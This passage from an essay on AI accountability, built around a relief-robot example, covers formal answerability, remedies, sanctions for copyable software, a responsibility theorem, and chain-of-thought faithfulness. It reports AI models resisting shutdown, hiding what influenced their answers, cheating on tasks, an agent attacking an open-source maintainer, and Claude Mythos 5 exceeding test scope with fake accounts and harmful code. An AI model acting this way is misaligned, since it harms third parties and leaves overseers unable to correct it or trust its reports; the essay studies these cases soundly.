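This definition excludes false answers and accounts whose reasons are all irrelevant, but it still allows some poor accounts. S1 could send all five facts, because nothing would then remain to support the answer. For the same reason, it could send its whole trace, however long, and leave the operator to search through it. It could also send only F1, which is necessary for the answer but means little to someone who doesn't know the norm. A stricter definition would require the reasons to be enough to support the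 answer, without any unnecessary ones. Only F1 and F2 together would meet it. Cranefield and colleagues acknowledge that their definition doesn't fully determine which reasons to give, and expect further questions to make up for this.

The definition handles forgetting better. S1 can't delete the map's age and then validly reply that it has no answer, because the test uses the full trace, not just the part S1 stored. A tester whose simulator records everything can detect the deletion, but an operator who sees only the reply can't.

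Cranefield and colleagues refer to Winikoff's *Debugging Agent Programs with "Why?" Questions* (2017) for a fuller model of how a program reasons. There, an explanation is an earlier point at which the program had a choice and a different choice would have prevented what happened. The program gives the nearest such point, and the questioner can ask "why?" again to go further back. Winikoff built on a tool by Ko and Myers that let programmers ask similar questions about simpler software and cut their debugging time to an eighth in one study. Those programmers could see the whole trace while they asked, whereas an operator may have seen only part of it and may ask days later.

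Winikoff's 2026 paper is about shortening the answer. If somebody asks the coffee program why it fetched its own staff card, the full explanation has six parts, including Ann's absence and a preference for kitchen coffee over shop coffee. If they ask why it fetched its own card *instead of a colleague's*, the explanation has only two parts, that it had its own card and that it preferred to use it. The operator's question about the direct route was of the second type.

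Participants in Winikoff's study somewhat preferred the shorter answers. But explanations had no clear benefit overall, and in some situations a full explanation was worse than none. A valid reply may therefore be unhelpful, so a tester should check whether operators make better decisions after reading it.

### How little S1 can store

S1 doesn't have to store its full trace to give valid replies. Cranefield and colleagues suggest looking for a function *f* that shortens the trace without changing the answer to any question in scope. Leaving out their notation for relevance, for every such question q, every possible trace τ and every way σ of filling in the blanks, the function must satisfy

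τ ⊨ σ(q) ⇔ *f*(τ) ⊨ σ(q),

where ⇔ means "exactly when". If the scope covers only maps, *f* can delete the battery level. It can even replace "two hours old" with "less than a day old", provided that the operator may ask only whether the map met the norm's limit.

In the relief case this last saving would have been a mistake. After the delay, the operator might well have asked whether a one-hour limit would have led S1 to request a mapping mission. The full trace shows that it would, but the operator could not have told this from "less than a day old". As with the clinic's files, somebody decides what to record before the question is asked.

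Storing everything also satisfies the condition, so a designer still has to search for the smallest trace that does. Cranefield and colleagues give no method for finding it. They also raise the reverse question of which queries can be answered from a given record, which may be more useful to engineers who already have a log. A tester can compare answers from the full and shortened traces over thousands of simulated missions. A single difference would prove that the shortened trace is inadequate, but if none appears, the simulations may still have missed one.

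For traditional BDI programs, the search may not be worth the effort. *Omniscient Debugging for Cognitive Agent Programs* (Koeman, 2017) presented an efficient way to store entire runs and showed that programs passed and failed the same tests whether or not recording was switched on. Storage could be a bigger problem for software agents built on language models. *A Survey on AgentOps* (2025) warns that developers may have to limit detailed snapshots to critical or sampled transactions, or to offline debugging. Non-specialists may also find stored traces hard to use, since most existing tools for analysing them are for developers, according to *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026).

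Privacy is another reason to store less, because a robot that works for several parties at once could reveal one party's business when answering another's questions. Where privacy matters less, as with the ages of maps and the routes taken in a disaster, it seems wiser to keep more than the agreed scope requires.

### From a list to a research programme

In 2026, Cranefield and Oren followed an accountability process from planning the task to choosing a remedy, pointing out unsolved problems along the way. Their earlier work had listed the properties a program must have. They also want software agents to demand accounts, not just give them. A program acting as account-taker would have to decide whether to open an inquiry, question the account-giver, judge its conduct and use its own powers to improve the system. It would need to ask "why" questions and also "what if" questions, such as whether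 S1 would have requested a mapping mission under a one-hour limit.

An account-taker also needs a standard. Cranefield and Oren prefer an acceptable minimum to the best possible performance, following the economist Herbert Simon's idea that people with limited time and knowledge look for an option that is good enough. The standard is hard to set when speed, safety and use of resources all matter. The account-taker may also be wrong about what is possible. An operator who doesn't know that a bridge has collapsed might allow two hours for a trip that now takes four. Standards therefore have to change with experience, but an account-taker that tightens them after every failure will eventually set one that no agent can meet.

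An account-giver that failed to meet the standard might still have a defence. If programs could always blame bad luck, nobody could hold them to account, so Cranefield and Oren suggest that they appeal to best practice. For example, a city council might maintain its storm drains to cope with rain expected once in 20 years, and accept about a 5% chance each year of something worse. If an extreme flood then causes widespread damage, the council can point out that other cities maintain their drains to the same standard.

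Cranefield and Oren leave open whether best practice is only a set of norms or also includes the evidence for them. The defence seems to need the evidence, because otherwise everyone who followed a bad rule would be excused once enough organisations had copied it. S1's norm shows only that S1 followed its own fleet's practice. To show that this was best practice, somebody would have to explain why a day-old map is good enough after an earthquake.

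The account-taker must also decide whether an inquiry is worth the effort. Suppose an inquiry would take 20 minutes and has a 10% chance of leading to a new norm that saves the fleet five hours. The expected saving is 30 minutes, so the inquiry is worthwhile for the fleet. But if ten robots share the saving equally, a robot that counts only its own expected saving of three minutes will not inquire. Cranefield and Oren recognise that the benefits may go to the wider society and that predicting them is often speculative. They suggest that programs might learn to estimate these benefits by reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its behaviour according to the rewards that follow.

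### Four remedies

The 2018 list mentions sanctions and changes to the account-giver's reasoning, but nothing that would help the wounded in zone X. Cranefield and Oren fill this gap with four types of remedy from Elizabeth Gibbons's work on public services. Gibbons (2015), in *Accountability for Children's Rights*, a working paper for UNICEF, gives examples of each:

| Remedy | Gibbons's example | Relief case |
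|---|---|---|
| Redress: putting the failure right or providing an alternative | Restoring a mobile vaccination service | The operator sends a large drone with the urgent supplies |
| Sanction | Dismissing the official responsible | None |
| Compensation | Paying for an illness caused by a lack of vaccines | None |
| Guarantee of non-repetition | Passing a law that all salt must contain iodine | The operator cuts the age limit for maps |

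One case can lead to several remedies. When Buenos Aires stopped delivering water by truck to a shantytown, residents sued the city. The court ordered the city to keep sending the trucks, as redress, and to start improving the piped supply so that the problem would not recur.

Only a sanction has to harm the account-giver. Redress and compensation help the people it has failed, and a guarantee of non-repetition protects people in future. Gibbons's remedies therefore differ from Bovens's seventh condition, which concerns what may happen to the account-giver. These remedies are also easier to apply to a robot, since the operator can send a drone or change a norm without deciding whether S1 could suffer a penalty.

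Guarantees of non-repetition have drawbacks. Cranefield and Oren compare them to the paperwork that universities impose on all staff after failures, and want remedies to target only those who need them. In their scenario, every drone has to adopt a new battery check after one falls in the cold, although perhaps only the drones from warm countries needed it. The extra mapping flights were a worse remedy because they prevented one kind of failure but caused another.

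### Testing in a simulated earthquake

Cranefield and Oren propose a testbed, a shared simulation in which researchers could compare programs, perhaps as a competition. It might use the earthquake scenario. Researchers would first test one skill at a time and script the others:

- deciding whether an account soundly explains what happened
- detecting that two parties have different models of the situation
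- choosing a sanction or remedy
- deciding when to start an inquiry

The researchers would then test the whole process over a longer period. The programs would start with plans and norms that work in a simple, predictable environment. They would gradually make the environment more complex and change the organisation's goals and values, to see whether accountability keeps performance up.

This could provide evidence missing from the Turin group's work if researchers ran the same simulation with and without accountability. They should also count the time spent on inquiries against any improvement. The proposal is still only a sketch, and a simulation can only include surprises that its designers thought of.

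The first skill on the list also needs a definition that Cranefield and Oren left out. They refer readers to the 2018 paper for the formula for answerability and the conditions for a valid reply. This is understandable in an article about future research, but a testbed needs such a rule to score an account as sound, and they offer no replacement. They also don't list the five properties again. The first three appear as discussions of norms, stored traces and dialogue, and the fourth mostly as remedies that change how a program works. Values receive much less attention than before.

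The article also adds Koppell's responsiveness and gives the example of a robot that cleans an office kitchen more often as a project deadline approaches. It suggests that language models might advise on questions, judgements and remedies, provided researchers can control the models' tendency to invent facts.

### How much of the list follows from the definitions

Answerability follows most directly from the definitions, since Bovens, Lindberg and Schedler all require an account-giver to explain its conduct. The argumentative property has a good basis in Bovens's debate stage, which requires that the account-taker can ask questions. It goes further than his definition because Cranefield and colleagues also want the two parties to argue about norms and values.

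The other three properties come from elsewhere. Expectation-awareness comes from the claim that accountability motivates people, which depends on their expecting to be held accountable. Bovens's definition doesn't require it, because an official can meet that definition without knowing it. Meta-cognition also relates to the purpose of accountability. A minister who explains a failure fully to parliament and then changes nothing has still been accountable for it. The fleet could also learn without S1 revising its own norms, because an engineer could install the new age limit by hand.

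Value-awareness is an addition from AI ethics. It is a sensible requirement for a rescue robot, but accountability does not depend on it, because a robot can give an honest account of a decision that ignored everyone's safety. Bovens says that account-takers need standards of good conduct, but they can apply those standards whether or not the account-giver shares them.

The list also doesn't require the account-taker to have any power or the account-giver to face possible consequences, though Bovens, Schedler and Lindberg all require at least one of these. It requires S1 only to *expect* that it may incur a sanction, so a program with a false expectation would pass. This is partly because Cranefield and colleagues set out to describe what a program must be able to do, and a right to punish belongs to somebody else. A robot with all five properties would be ready to be held to account, but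 its owners would still have to give someone the right to question it.

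## Whether software can be the accountable party

The five properties would let S1 answer the operator's questions, but they don't settle whether S1 is the right party to ask. Cranefield and colleagues treat a software agent as a possible account-giver. Chopra and Singh allow only people and organisations in that role, as do some lawyers and philosophers. The choice determines whom a victim can sue, whom a regulator can question and what either can do about a bad answer.

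### Why fines and prison don't carry over

In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) asked when accountability for AI is impossible to achieve. They reviewed 15 papers and reanalysed 27 interviews from their own broader project. The interviewees were AI professionals with an average of six years' experience, recruited through LinkedIn and personal contacts. Thirteen had a technical perspective, seven a legal one and seven a mixed social and technical one. One researcher coded all the transcripts, and the others reviewed the codes.

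Many interviewees doubted that anyone could sanction software. An engineering manager could not think of a penalty, because "we cannot put an algorithm to jail". A computer science professor compared software to a dog that bites someone, in which case the victim sues the owner. A strategy adviser thought it was probably wrong to punish a machine that nobody could rehabilitate. In eight interview passages, interviewees said sanctions were impossible but gave no legal or moral basis. None of the 15 papers made that claim without one.

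The interviews are evidence of how people in the industry think, but a sample of this kind can't show how common these views are, let alone whether they are correct. The adviser's remark is open to challenge because developers retrain models all the time. Nguyen and colleagues' theory also weakens their conclusion. They treat being accountable as a status that institutions create, like being a company director. Institutions can change their rules, and Nguyen and colleagues accept that accountability may become possible if the arrangement changes deeply enough.

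Kolt (2025) argues in *Governing AI Agents* that legal penalties work on people because people care about money, freedom and reputation. Software doesn't value these things by default, so a fine or a prison sentence wouldn't deter it. A designer could build in some self-interest, but Kolt thinks this could backfire. A program that valued its own money would have a conflict of interest when handling a client's, and one that valued its freedom would have a reason to resist being shut down. Penalties are also aimed at bad motives, whereas software often fails because it isn't competent. For example, a fine wouldn't correct a customer service program that gets the company's refund policy wrong.

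S1's delay fits this last point. S1 was already trying to reach zone X as quickly as its norms allowed, so no threat could have made it arrive sooner.

Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, raises an objection that doesn't depend on what software wants. Fenoglio argues that only the people using a language model decide whether its output is correct and whether it counts as a reason, and only they answer for relying on it. The argument draws on the philosopher Robert Brandom, who describes language as a game of giving and asking for reasons. To make a commitment in this game, a party must hold a position in which others can challenge it, sanction it and withdraw its entitlements. This position is a social standing, not an ability, so testing a program's behaviour can't show that it has one. On this view, S1 could answer every question perfectly and still not be accountable.

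Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give software such a position. This concession matters because the relief fleet seems to be partway there. The operator challenged S1's account and gave its urgent delivery to a drone. But the practice Fenoglio describes is reciprocal, and S1 never questioned anyone else's reasons, including those behind the norm that delayed it. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, more clearly separates whether a machine understands the norms it works under from the institutional question of who can be held accountable for its actions.

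### Judging sanctions by their effects

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can assign separately, and think it is a mistake to begin by asking what software really is. A society could, for instance, make a program subject to sanctions without giving it a vote or believing that it is conscious. Maritime law offers a precedent. If a ship causes damage and its owner is out of reach, a court can arrest the ship and sell it to pay the claim, even though a ship isn't conscious.

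Leibo and colleagues suggest several sanctions for software. One is a deposit or insurance policy that pays for any harm, which they call a "digital peculium" after the fund that Roman slave owners gave to slaves who did business for them. Authorities could also cut a program off from communication networks or cancel its registration. Sanctions of this kind can serve four purposes:

- deterring violations
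- satisfying people's desire for justice
- taking a faulty program out of service
- reforming it

Only deterrence requires the software to care about what it loses. Kolt's main objection therefore doesn't apply to the other three purposes, or to the use of a deposit to compensate victims. But a €10,000 deposit would cover only a fifth of €50,000 in harm. In Roman law the fund also capped the owner's liability, and a modern version that did the same would give owners less reason to be careful.

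The comparison with ships is of limited help because arresting a ship puts pressure on an owner who wants it back. Leibo and colleagues most want to sanction software directly when it has no identifiable owner, which leaves nobody to pressure. A court could still seize any money the program had.

They give three reasons why requiring every program to have an owner isn't enough. An owner may die while the program goes on earning money and paying for its own servers. An owner may hide behind shell companies. And an owner who is easy to find may avoid liability by arguing that they couldn't have foreseen what the program did. Legislators could address the third problem by making owners liable even for harm they couldn't have foreseen. The first two are harder to solve because there may be no living or identifiable owner to hold liable.

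### How copying defeats sanctions

People find it hard to escape a bad record because they can't easily change their bodies or relationships. Leibo and colleagues call this difficulty "identity friction", and software has very little of it. A banned program can copy itself and register again, much as a "phoenix company" closes to escape its debts and reopens under another name.

Suppose a delivery program can gain €50 by breaking a rule and has a 50% chance of getting caught. A ban would cost it €200 in lost business, so the expected loss is €100 and it does better to obey. If a copy can register under a new name for €10 and take over the business, the ban costs only €10 and the expected loss falls to €5. The authorities could require a €120 deposit with each registration and keep it after a violation. The expected loss would then be half of €130, or €65, which is more than the €50 gain,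 so the program would again do better to obey.

Copying also makes it unclear whom to sanction. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty. Anna gets the blame whenever either twin misbehaves. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If both twins are content as long as one of them succeeds, Anna may confess to everything so that Betty can carry on. A court would have to treat the twins as two agents in the first case and as one in the second. By the same reasoning, a court that wants to deter software must group programs by shared goals, which names and model numbers don't reliably indicate.

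In Arbel and colleagues' main example, a home assistant makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up a slow internet connection. The copies consult other companies' models, and the house ends up using a defence contractor's network without permission. When investigators arrive three months later, some of the programs no longer exist. Arbel and colleagues distinguish two problems of identity. The "thin" problem is finding the person behind a program's actions, and the "thick" problem is finding the group of programs that acted together for the same ends.

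Their solution to both is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp. Like an ordinary company, it could own property, make contracts and defend itself in court. Software would run it, but identifiable people would own it, which solves the thin problem. An action would count as the A-corp's only if it carried the A-corp's secure digital certificate. Whichever program held the certificate could spend the A-corp's money, so it would have a strong reason to share control only with programs that had the same goals. A-corps that shared control carelessly would go bankrupt. Arbel and colleagues expect that, over time, each surviving A-corp would come to behave like a single agent that a court can usefully fine.

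The plan depends on software needing resources, above all computing power, to achieve its goals. This partly answers Kolt, because a program that needs money to finish its work doesn't have to value money for its own sake. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that theorists usually consider the pursuit of resources a danger of AI, but they propose to use it as leverage. However, a program that protects its resources may also have a reason to hide its violations or resist shutdown, which is close to Kolt's worry. An A-corp's human owners also lose money when it pays a fine, so much of the deterrent might work through them.

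Each of these remedies rests on a different assumption:

| Remedy | What it can achieve | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Deposit or insurance | Pays victims | The sum covers the harm, and nobody can operate without paying it |
| Loss of access or registration | Stops further harm | Copies can't return under another name |
| Retraining | Prevents a repeat | The correction reaches every copy with the same fault |
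| Penalties shared with supervising and partner programs | Gives others a reason to keep watch | They can see what the program is doing |
| A-corp | Gives courts something to fine | Software needs resources it can lose, and guards its certificate |

The table omits deletion because it may not deter a program much. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments at Palisade Research in which some AI models sabotaged attempts to shut them down, and did so more often after reading that the computer held their only copy. This suggests that the threat of deleting one copy might have less effect on a model that has many.

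### If the operator only has to punish silence

Lindberg's definition requires only a right to punish a refusal to explain, which is less than most of these remedies provide. That right is fairly easy to apply to a robot, since the operator could keep S1 in the depot until it answers. This would require only the goal S1 already has, delivering supplies, and a rule that it can't leave before explaining the last delivery. S1 wouldn't need to dislike the depot or care about money, so designers could avoid building in the self-interest that Kolt warns about.

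Copying would also be less of a problem, because to punish silence the operator only has to work out which copy holds the record, not which one is to blame. But if S1's record were deleted along with a copy, the replacement would have nothing to report, and keeping the replacement in the depot would achieve nothing. S1's record therefore has to be stored somewhere that outlasts S1.

This right would make S1 accountable in Lindberg's sense for deliveries over which it has enough discretion, even if S1 arrived late every day and lost nothing as a result.

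Stricter definitions require consequences for the conduct itself, and the two most likely for a robot are losing permissions and being retrained. Bovens would accept both if they followed from the operator's judgement, since he counts even an account-taker's power to block decisions as a consequence. Loss of permissions also has a long history in law. Kolt notes that a principal can end the relationship by revoking the agent's authority, and treats this as one of the main ways to enforce the agent's duties.

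Whether retraining is a punishment depends on what it changes. If engineers teach S1 to judge old maps better, they help it towards its goal of delivering supplies. If they train it to care less about deliveries, they set that goal back, and Arbel and colleagues observe that AI systems may resist such changes for this reason. The retraining most like a punishment is therefore also the kind a program has most reason to resist. If several robots run the same model, retraining it also changes robots that did nothing wrong, which is normal when a manufacturer repairs a fault but would be odd as a punishment.

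### Can one accountable party always be found?

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026) argue in *The Accountability Horizon* that in some groups of people and programs, no set of individuals can bear full responsibility for the result. This matters if software can't be accountable, because someone else then has to be. They focus on feedback loops that include at least one person and one program, such as traders who react to a trading program that reacts to them.

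They require any division of responsibility to meet four axioms:

1. **Attributability:** a party bears responsibility for an outcome only if its actions affected the outcome's probability.
2. **Foreseeability:** a party's share can't exceed the probability with which it could have foreseen the outcome, given what it knew and did.
3. **Non-vacuity:** at least one party's share is above some minimum.
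4. **Completeness:** the shares add up to 1.

They also measure each program's autonomy by multiplying two numbers between 0 and 1. The first is the proportion of its actions that its human supervisor would not approve, and the second is how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. A program that scores 0.9 and 0.7 has an autonomy of 0.63. Let Λ be the lowest autonomy of any program in the mixed loops, and *n* the number of parties in the smallest such loop.

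The proof is short. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that nobody in the loop can foresee its results with a probability above 1 − Λ, because every prediction depends on a program that others can't fully predict. By the second axiom, each party's share is then at most 1 − Λ, so the whole loop can bear at most *n*(1 − Λ). Parties outside the loop had no effect on the result, so they bear nothing. The shares can't add up to 1 if

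*n*(1 − Λ) < 1, which means Λ > 1 − 1/*n*.

This threshold is the "accountability horizon". In an invented trading firm whose smallest loop has three parties, it is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.667:

| Autonomy Λ | Most responsibility the loop can bear | Share left over |
|---|---|---|
| 0.621 | 1.137 | None |
| 0.667 | 1.000 | None |
| 0.700 | 0.900 | 10% |
| 0.867 | 0.399 | 60% |

At 0.621, the firm can divide all the responsibility among individuals. If its programs become slightly more independent and reach 0.700, a tenth of the responsibility belongs to nobody. This threshold exists only when there is a mixed loop. Officials who review a program's drafts before acting can be fully responsible however autonomous the program is, as long as it doesn't react to them within the same decision.

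Tibebu and Shemtaga also generated 3,000 random groups of five people and five programs. Responsibility was left over in every group above the threshold and in none below it. They acknowledge that the simulation only checks the model's internal consistency. It calculated the leftover share from the same formula as the threshold, so a different result would have meant a programming error. Nobody has yet measured these kinds of autonomy in a working system and compared the predictions with what happened.

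### Problems with the theorem

The second axiom is the weakest part. Suppose a driver overtakes on a blind bend, knowing this causes a crash one time in twenty. If there is a crash, the axiom limits the driver's share of the responsibility to 5%. Most people would say the driver is almost entirely responsible, because the risk was foreseeable even though the crash was unlikely.

This also affects the threshold. In a loop of two people and a program with no autonomy, where each could foresee a rare accident with a probability of 5%, the three together can bear at most 15% of the responsibility. The other 85% is left over, although Λ is 0 and the threshold is 0.667. Tibebu and Shemtaga say that a complete division always exists below the threshold, but their argument assumes that the parties' probabilities of foreseeing the outcome add up to at least 1, which is false for most accidents.

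The limit on foresight also fails for common outcomes. If deliveries in some loop are late nine times out of ten, anyone can predict a late delivery with 90% confidence, however autonomous the programs are. An intermediate step for two parties, in an appendix, does account for how often the outcome usually happens, but the limit in the main proof doesn't. The formula therefore doesn't show where dividing responsibility becomes impossible. A simpler result still holds, with or without AI: if nobody's share can exceed their foresight and the shares must add up to 1, no division will work for some outcomes.

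The threshold also rises with the number of parties in the loop, from 0.5 for two to 0.9 for ten, because ten parties can each take a small share. Adding people makes responsibility easier to divide, but in practice finding anyone who will answer for the outcome becomes harder, which is known as the problem of many hands.

Many institutions don't accept all four axioms. Courts sometimes hold each of several defendants liable for the whole of a harm, and a RACI chart lists one accountable person whether or not that person could have foreseen the result. Tibebu and Shemtaga show how much the impossibility result depends on such choices. If a three-party loop has to account for only 90% of the responsibility, the threshold rises to 0.7. If it is enough that the group as a whole caused the outcome, the impossibility result no longer holds.

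They also say that more oversight or transparency can't solve the problem at a given level of autonomy. This is partly a matter of definition, because they count explaining a program's beliefs to its supervisor as reducing autonomy rather than improving oversight. Such an explanation can lower the program's autonomy score and bring the group back below the threshold.

Most importantly, the theorem concerns how to divide backward-looking responsibility, not who has to give an account. Every trader in the invented firm could still answer questions about their own decisions, and the firm's director could answer for all of them, as Harold does for his bakery in Baldoni and colleagues' example. None of the axioms mentions questions, explanations or an account-taker, so even a correct version of the theorem would leave accountability in Bovens's sense intact.

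It probably wouldn't apply to S1's delay either. The operator set the priorities and the norm beforehand and asked questions afterwards, so there was no loop between the operator and S1 during the delivery. There would have been one if the operator had kept redirecting S1 as it drove.

### The official answer: people remain accountable

Governments have so far preferred to leave accountability with people. In 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority issued its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which Tibebu and Shemtaga describe as the first specifically for such systems. According to their summary, it recommends limiting risks through design, making humans meaningfully accountable, adding technical controls and enabling end users to take responsibility. The EU's AI Act also places duties on the organisations that provide and deploy AI.

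This is a sensible default for the relief fleet, where everyone knows who the operator is and the operator can change S1's norms. It works less well when the person in charge has no real authority. Nguyen and colleagues call this "nominal responsibility", and the word "meaningfully" in Singapore's recommendation is presumably there to exclude it. If the operator had been unable to redirect or stop S1, naming them as accountable would only have given the victims someone to blame.

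The official answer also depends on finding the right person. Nguyen and colleagues describe an AI agent, run with the open-source software OpenClaw, that proposed a change to matplotlib, a popular programming library. After a maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a personal attack on him. It had accounts on several websites under a human-like identity, and for over a week nobody could identify its operator. The maintainer estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side.

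Nguyen and colleagues found 17 of their 20 conditions for unaccountability in this case. But the operator did exist, and was only hard to find for a week. A rule tying every agent to a registered person, which Arbel and colleagues call thin identity, would have solved much of the problem without requiring the agent itself to be accountable for anything.

### What would settle the dispute

No experiment can settle Fenoglio's part of the disagreement. If accountability requires a position among people who give and assess reasons, only an institution can create that position, and a program's behaviour cannot show whether the program is accountable. Anyone writing a requirements specification has to decide whether to use that definition.

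The disagreement about deterrence is easier to test. Arbel and colleagues have built an online simulation in which visitors can change the legal incentives and see how language models respond. This can show that models react to a stated penalty, but not that penalties for software add anything to penalties for its owners. To find that out, researchers could run the same simulated fleet under four arrangements:

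| | Owner pays nothing | Owner pays for violations |
|---|---|---|
| **Software loses nothing** | No sanctions | Human accountability only |
| **Software loses funds or access** | Software accountability only | Both |

They would need to count concealed violations and attempts to resist shutdown as well as detected violations. If the fleet behaved just as well when only the owner paid, there would be little reason to sanction software as a deterrent. Deposits could still compensate victims without anyone treating the software as an account-giver. If sanctions on software reduced violations further without increasing concealment, Kolt's warning would be much weaker.

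The researchers should then repeat the test with programs that can copy themselves and register under new names. If the registry can't recognise a banned program when it returns, the authorities will still have to rely on the human owner.

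## Whether an account must be true to what happened inside the agent

Keeping S1 in the depot until it explains a late delivery is worthwhile only if the explanation is good, and the fields disagree about what makes an explanation good. Security researchers compare an account with the record. Cranefield and colleagues' 2018 formula similarly requires S1's answer to follow from the trace of its reasoning. For Scott and Lyman, an account succeeds if its audience accepts it. Bovens wants an account-taker to be able to question the account before passing judgement.

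### One reply, judged three ways

Suppose S1 had given the operator a different reason for not requesting a mapping mission: "The mapping drones were searching for survivors, and I didn't want to take one away from that." The drones really were searching for survivors, but S1 never looked at their schedule. Its record shows only that it read the age of the map, applied the norm and drove on.

| Standard | Question to ask | Result for this reply |
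|---|---|---|
| Matches the record | Does S1's trace support the reason? | Fails, because S1 never checked what the drones were doing |
| Acceptable to the audience | Would the operator and the medical staff accept it? | Probably passes, since survivors come first |
| Survives questioning | Can S1 defend it in detail? | Depends on what the operator can check |

Questioning is a much better test of an account when the account-taker has some independent evidence. An operator who asks only whether the drones were busy will find that they were, but one who has the log can ask when S1 checked, and S1 will have no good answer. S1's original answer, by contrast, matches the record but might not satisfy a doctor in zone X.

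Researchers who study robots' explanations often measure whether people find the explanations acceptable. Winikoff asked participants whether a pancake-making robot's explanation was satisfying, had enough detail and seemed complete, and whether they trusted the robot. A false explanation could get equally good ratings, but the approach is reasonable for a BDI program, because its explanation comes from the same beliefs and preferences that it acted on.

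### When the reasons are also output

A software agent built on a language model has no separate store of beliefs and intentions to look up. Its log can reliably record which messages it received, which tools it used and which files it changed. The reasons it gives are text that the model wrote, either while working (its "chain of thought") or later, in reply to a question. That text may leave out what caused the agent to act as it did.

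This is a problem for the 2018 formula. Suppose that S1 runs on a language model, and that it wrote "the map is only two hours old, so I can't request a mission" before driving on. The operator asks which condition for a request was not met, and S1 answers that the map was too recent. This answer follows from the trace, so it satisfies the formula. But S1 might have driven on regardless of the norm, perhaps because its training rewarded it for continuing to move. To find out, an engineer would have to rerun the mission without the norm. If S1 still didn't request mapping, the norm had made no difference.

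The formula assumes that the record describes what produced the action. A tamper-evident log doesn't confirm this, because it proves only that nobody has altered the text since S1 wrote it.

### Experiments with planted hints

Researchers call a model's reasoning faithful if it states the factors that influenced the answer. Anthropic researchers tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that an expert favours option C. If a model changes its answer to C when the hint is added, the hint probably caused the change, so a faithful explanation should mention it.

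*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarises results in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Unfaithful explanations were longer than faithful ones, so an operator shouldn't take a detailed answer as a sign of honesty. In another part of the study, reinforcement learning led models to rely on the hints more, but they mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

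Young then tested 12 models that anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions, once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints influenced the answer in 10,276 of them. The most faithful model acknowledged the hint in 89.9% of such cases and the least faithful in 39.7%. A model's family and training method predicted its faithfulness better than its size did. Low faithfulness is therefore avoidable in language models, and a buyer could reasonably make faithfulness a criterion when choosing one.

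These percentages are approximate because they depend on a judgement about what counts as an acknowledgement. Young found that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

Young also searched for keywords that would indicate an acknowledgement and found them in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning texts but in only about 28.6% of their final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and then suppress it. A keyword count can't establish that, because a model may mention a hint only to dismiss it. Even so, S1's operator would miss a great deal by reading S1's replies without the reasoning behind them.

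Omissions may also be selective. Young cites a study of 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If S1 behaved this way, it would tell the operator about the bad map that delayed it but not about the tip that helped it arrive early, even though other robots could have used that tip.

Planted hints are artificial, but models can be unfaithful without them. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that argue for the same answer to logically contradictory questions. For example, a model might argue that one river is longer than another, then argue that it is shorter when the question is reversed. At least one of those arguments can't be the real basis for its answer. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful, but not entirely.

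All these experiments are better at detecting bad explanations than at confirming good ones, because a model that mentions the planted hint may still leave out an influence that nobody planted. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) cites a more general objection by Parcalabescu and Frank, that such tests can be seen as measuring whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other rather than how the model works inside. An operator mostly needs to know what would have changed S1's behaviour, and consistency across altered reruns is useful evidence of this even if the inner workings remain unknown.

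### Training models to confess

If models don't disclose what influenced them unprompted, developers can try training them to. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes how OpenAI trained a model to write a separate confession after its main answer. The reward for the confession depends only on its honesty and is separate from the reward for the task, so a model that cheated would lose no reward by admitting it. The method missed few cases of misbehaviour.

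This arrangement resembles the safe inquiry that Bovens thought an organisation needs to learn from its mistakes. It is harder to reconcile with his requirement that an account-giver may face consequences. If operators began to retrain or withdraw robots because of what the robots confessed, and the robots' training reflected this, the incentive to conceal misconduct would return.

A small reproduction by the blogger abhishuoza, using a model with about 8 billion parameters, supports the basic result. The model continued to cheat on its tasks, but its confessions became more honest with training. They stayed honest when instructions pressured the model to be dishonest, unless those instructions were an explicit jailbreak, meaning a prompt designed to override its training. However, honesty depended heavily on whether the model could check its own work, since even an honest model can't confess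 to a mistake it hasn't noticed.

*Split Personality Training* describes two other approaches. In one, researchers trained models to admit factual mistakes on simple questions, and found that the models then also admitted to hidden objectives they had not been trained to reveal. This is encouraging because developers can easily check simple facts but may not know what objectives a model is hiding.

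The other approach, split personality training, adds a second, honest "personality" to the model in a separate set of parameters. These are switched off while the model works, so training them can't change how it does its job. Confession training could, because it alters the parameters the model uses for its ordinary work. But a separate personality makes it less clear whose account the operator is getting. If S1's honest personality took no part in planning the route, its report is perhaps closer to a well-informed witness's than to S1's own. This matters if account-givers must explain their *own* conduct, as Bovens requires, but not if the report only has to match the record.

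### What Mythos 5 said and what it did

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, was running hacking exercises with real internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the company's model Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. In the most serious case, it tried to get harmful code into a stranger's software project and used fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

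While it was doing this, Mythos 5 described the people it was targeting as simulated characters in the exercise. If that had been true, it would have been a good justification, of the type Scott and Lyman call "denial of injury".

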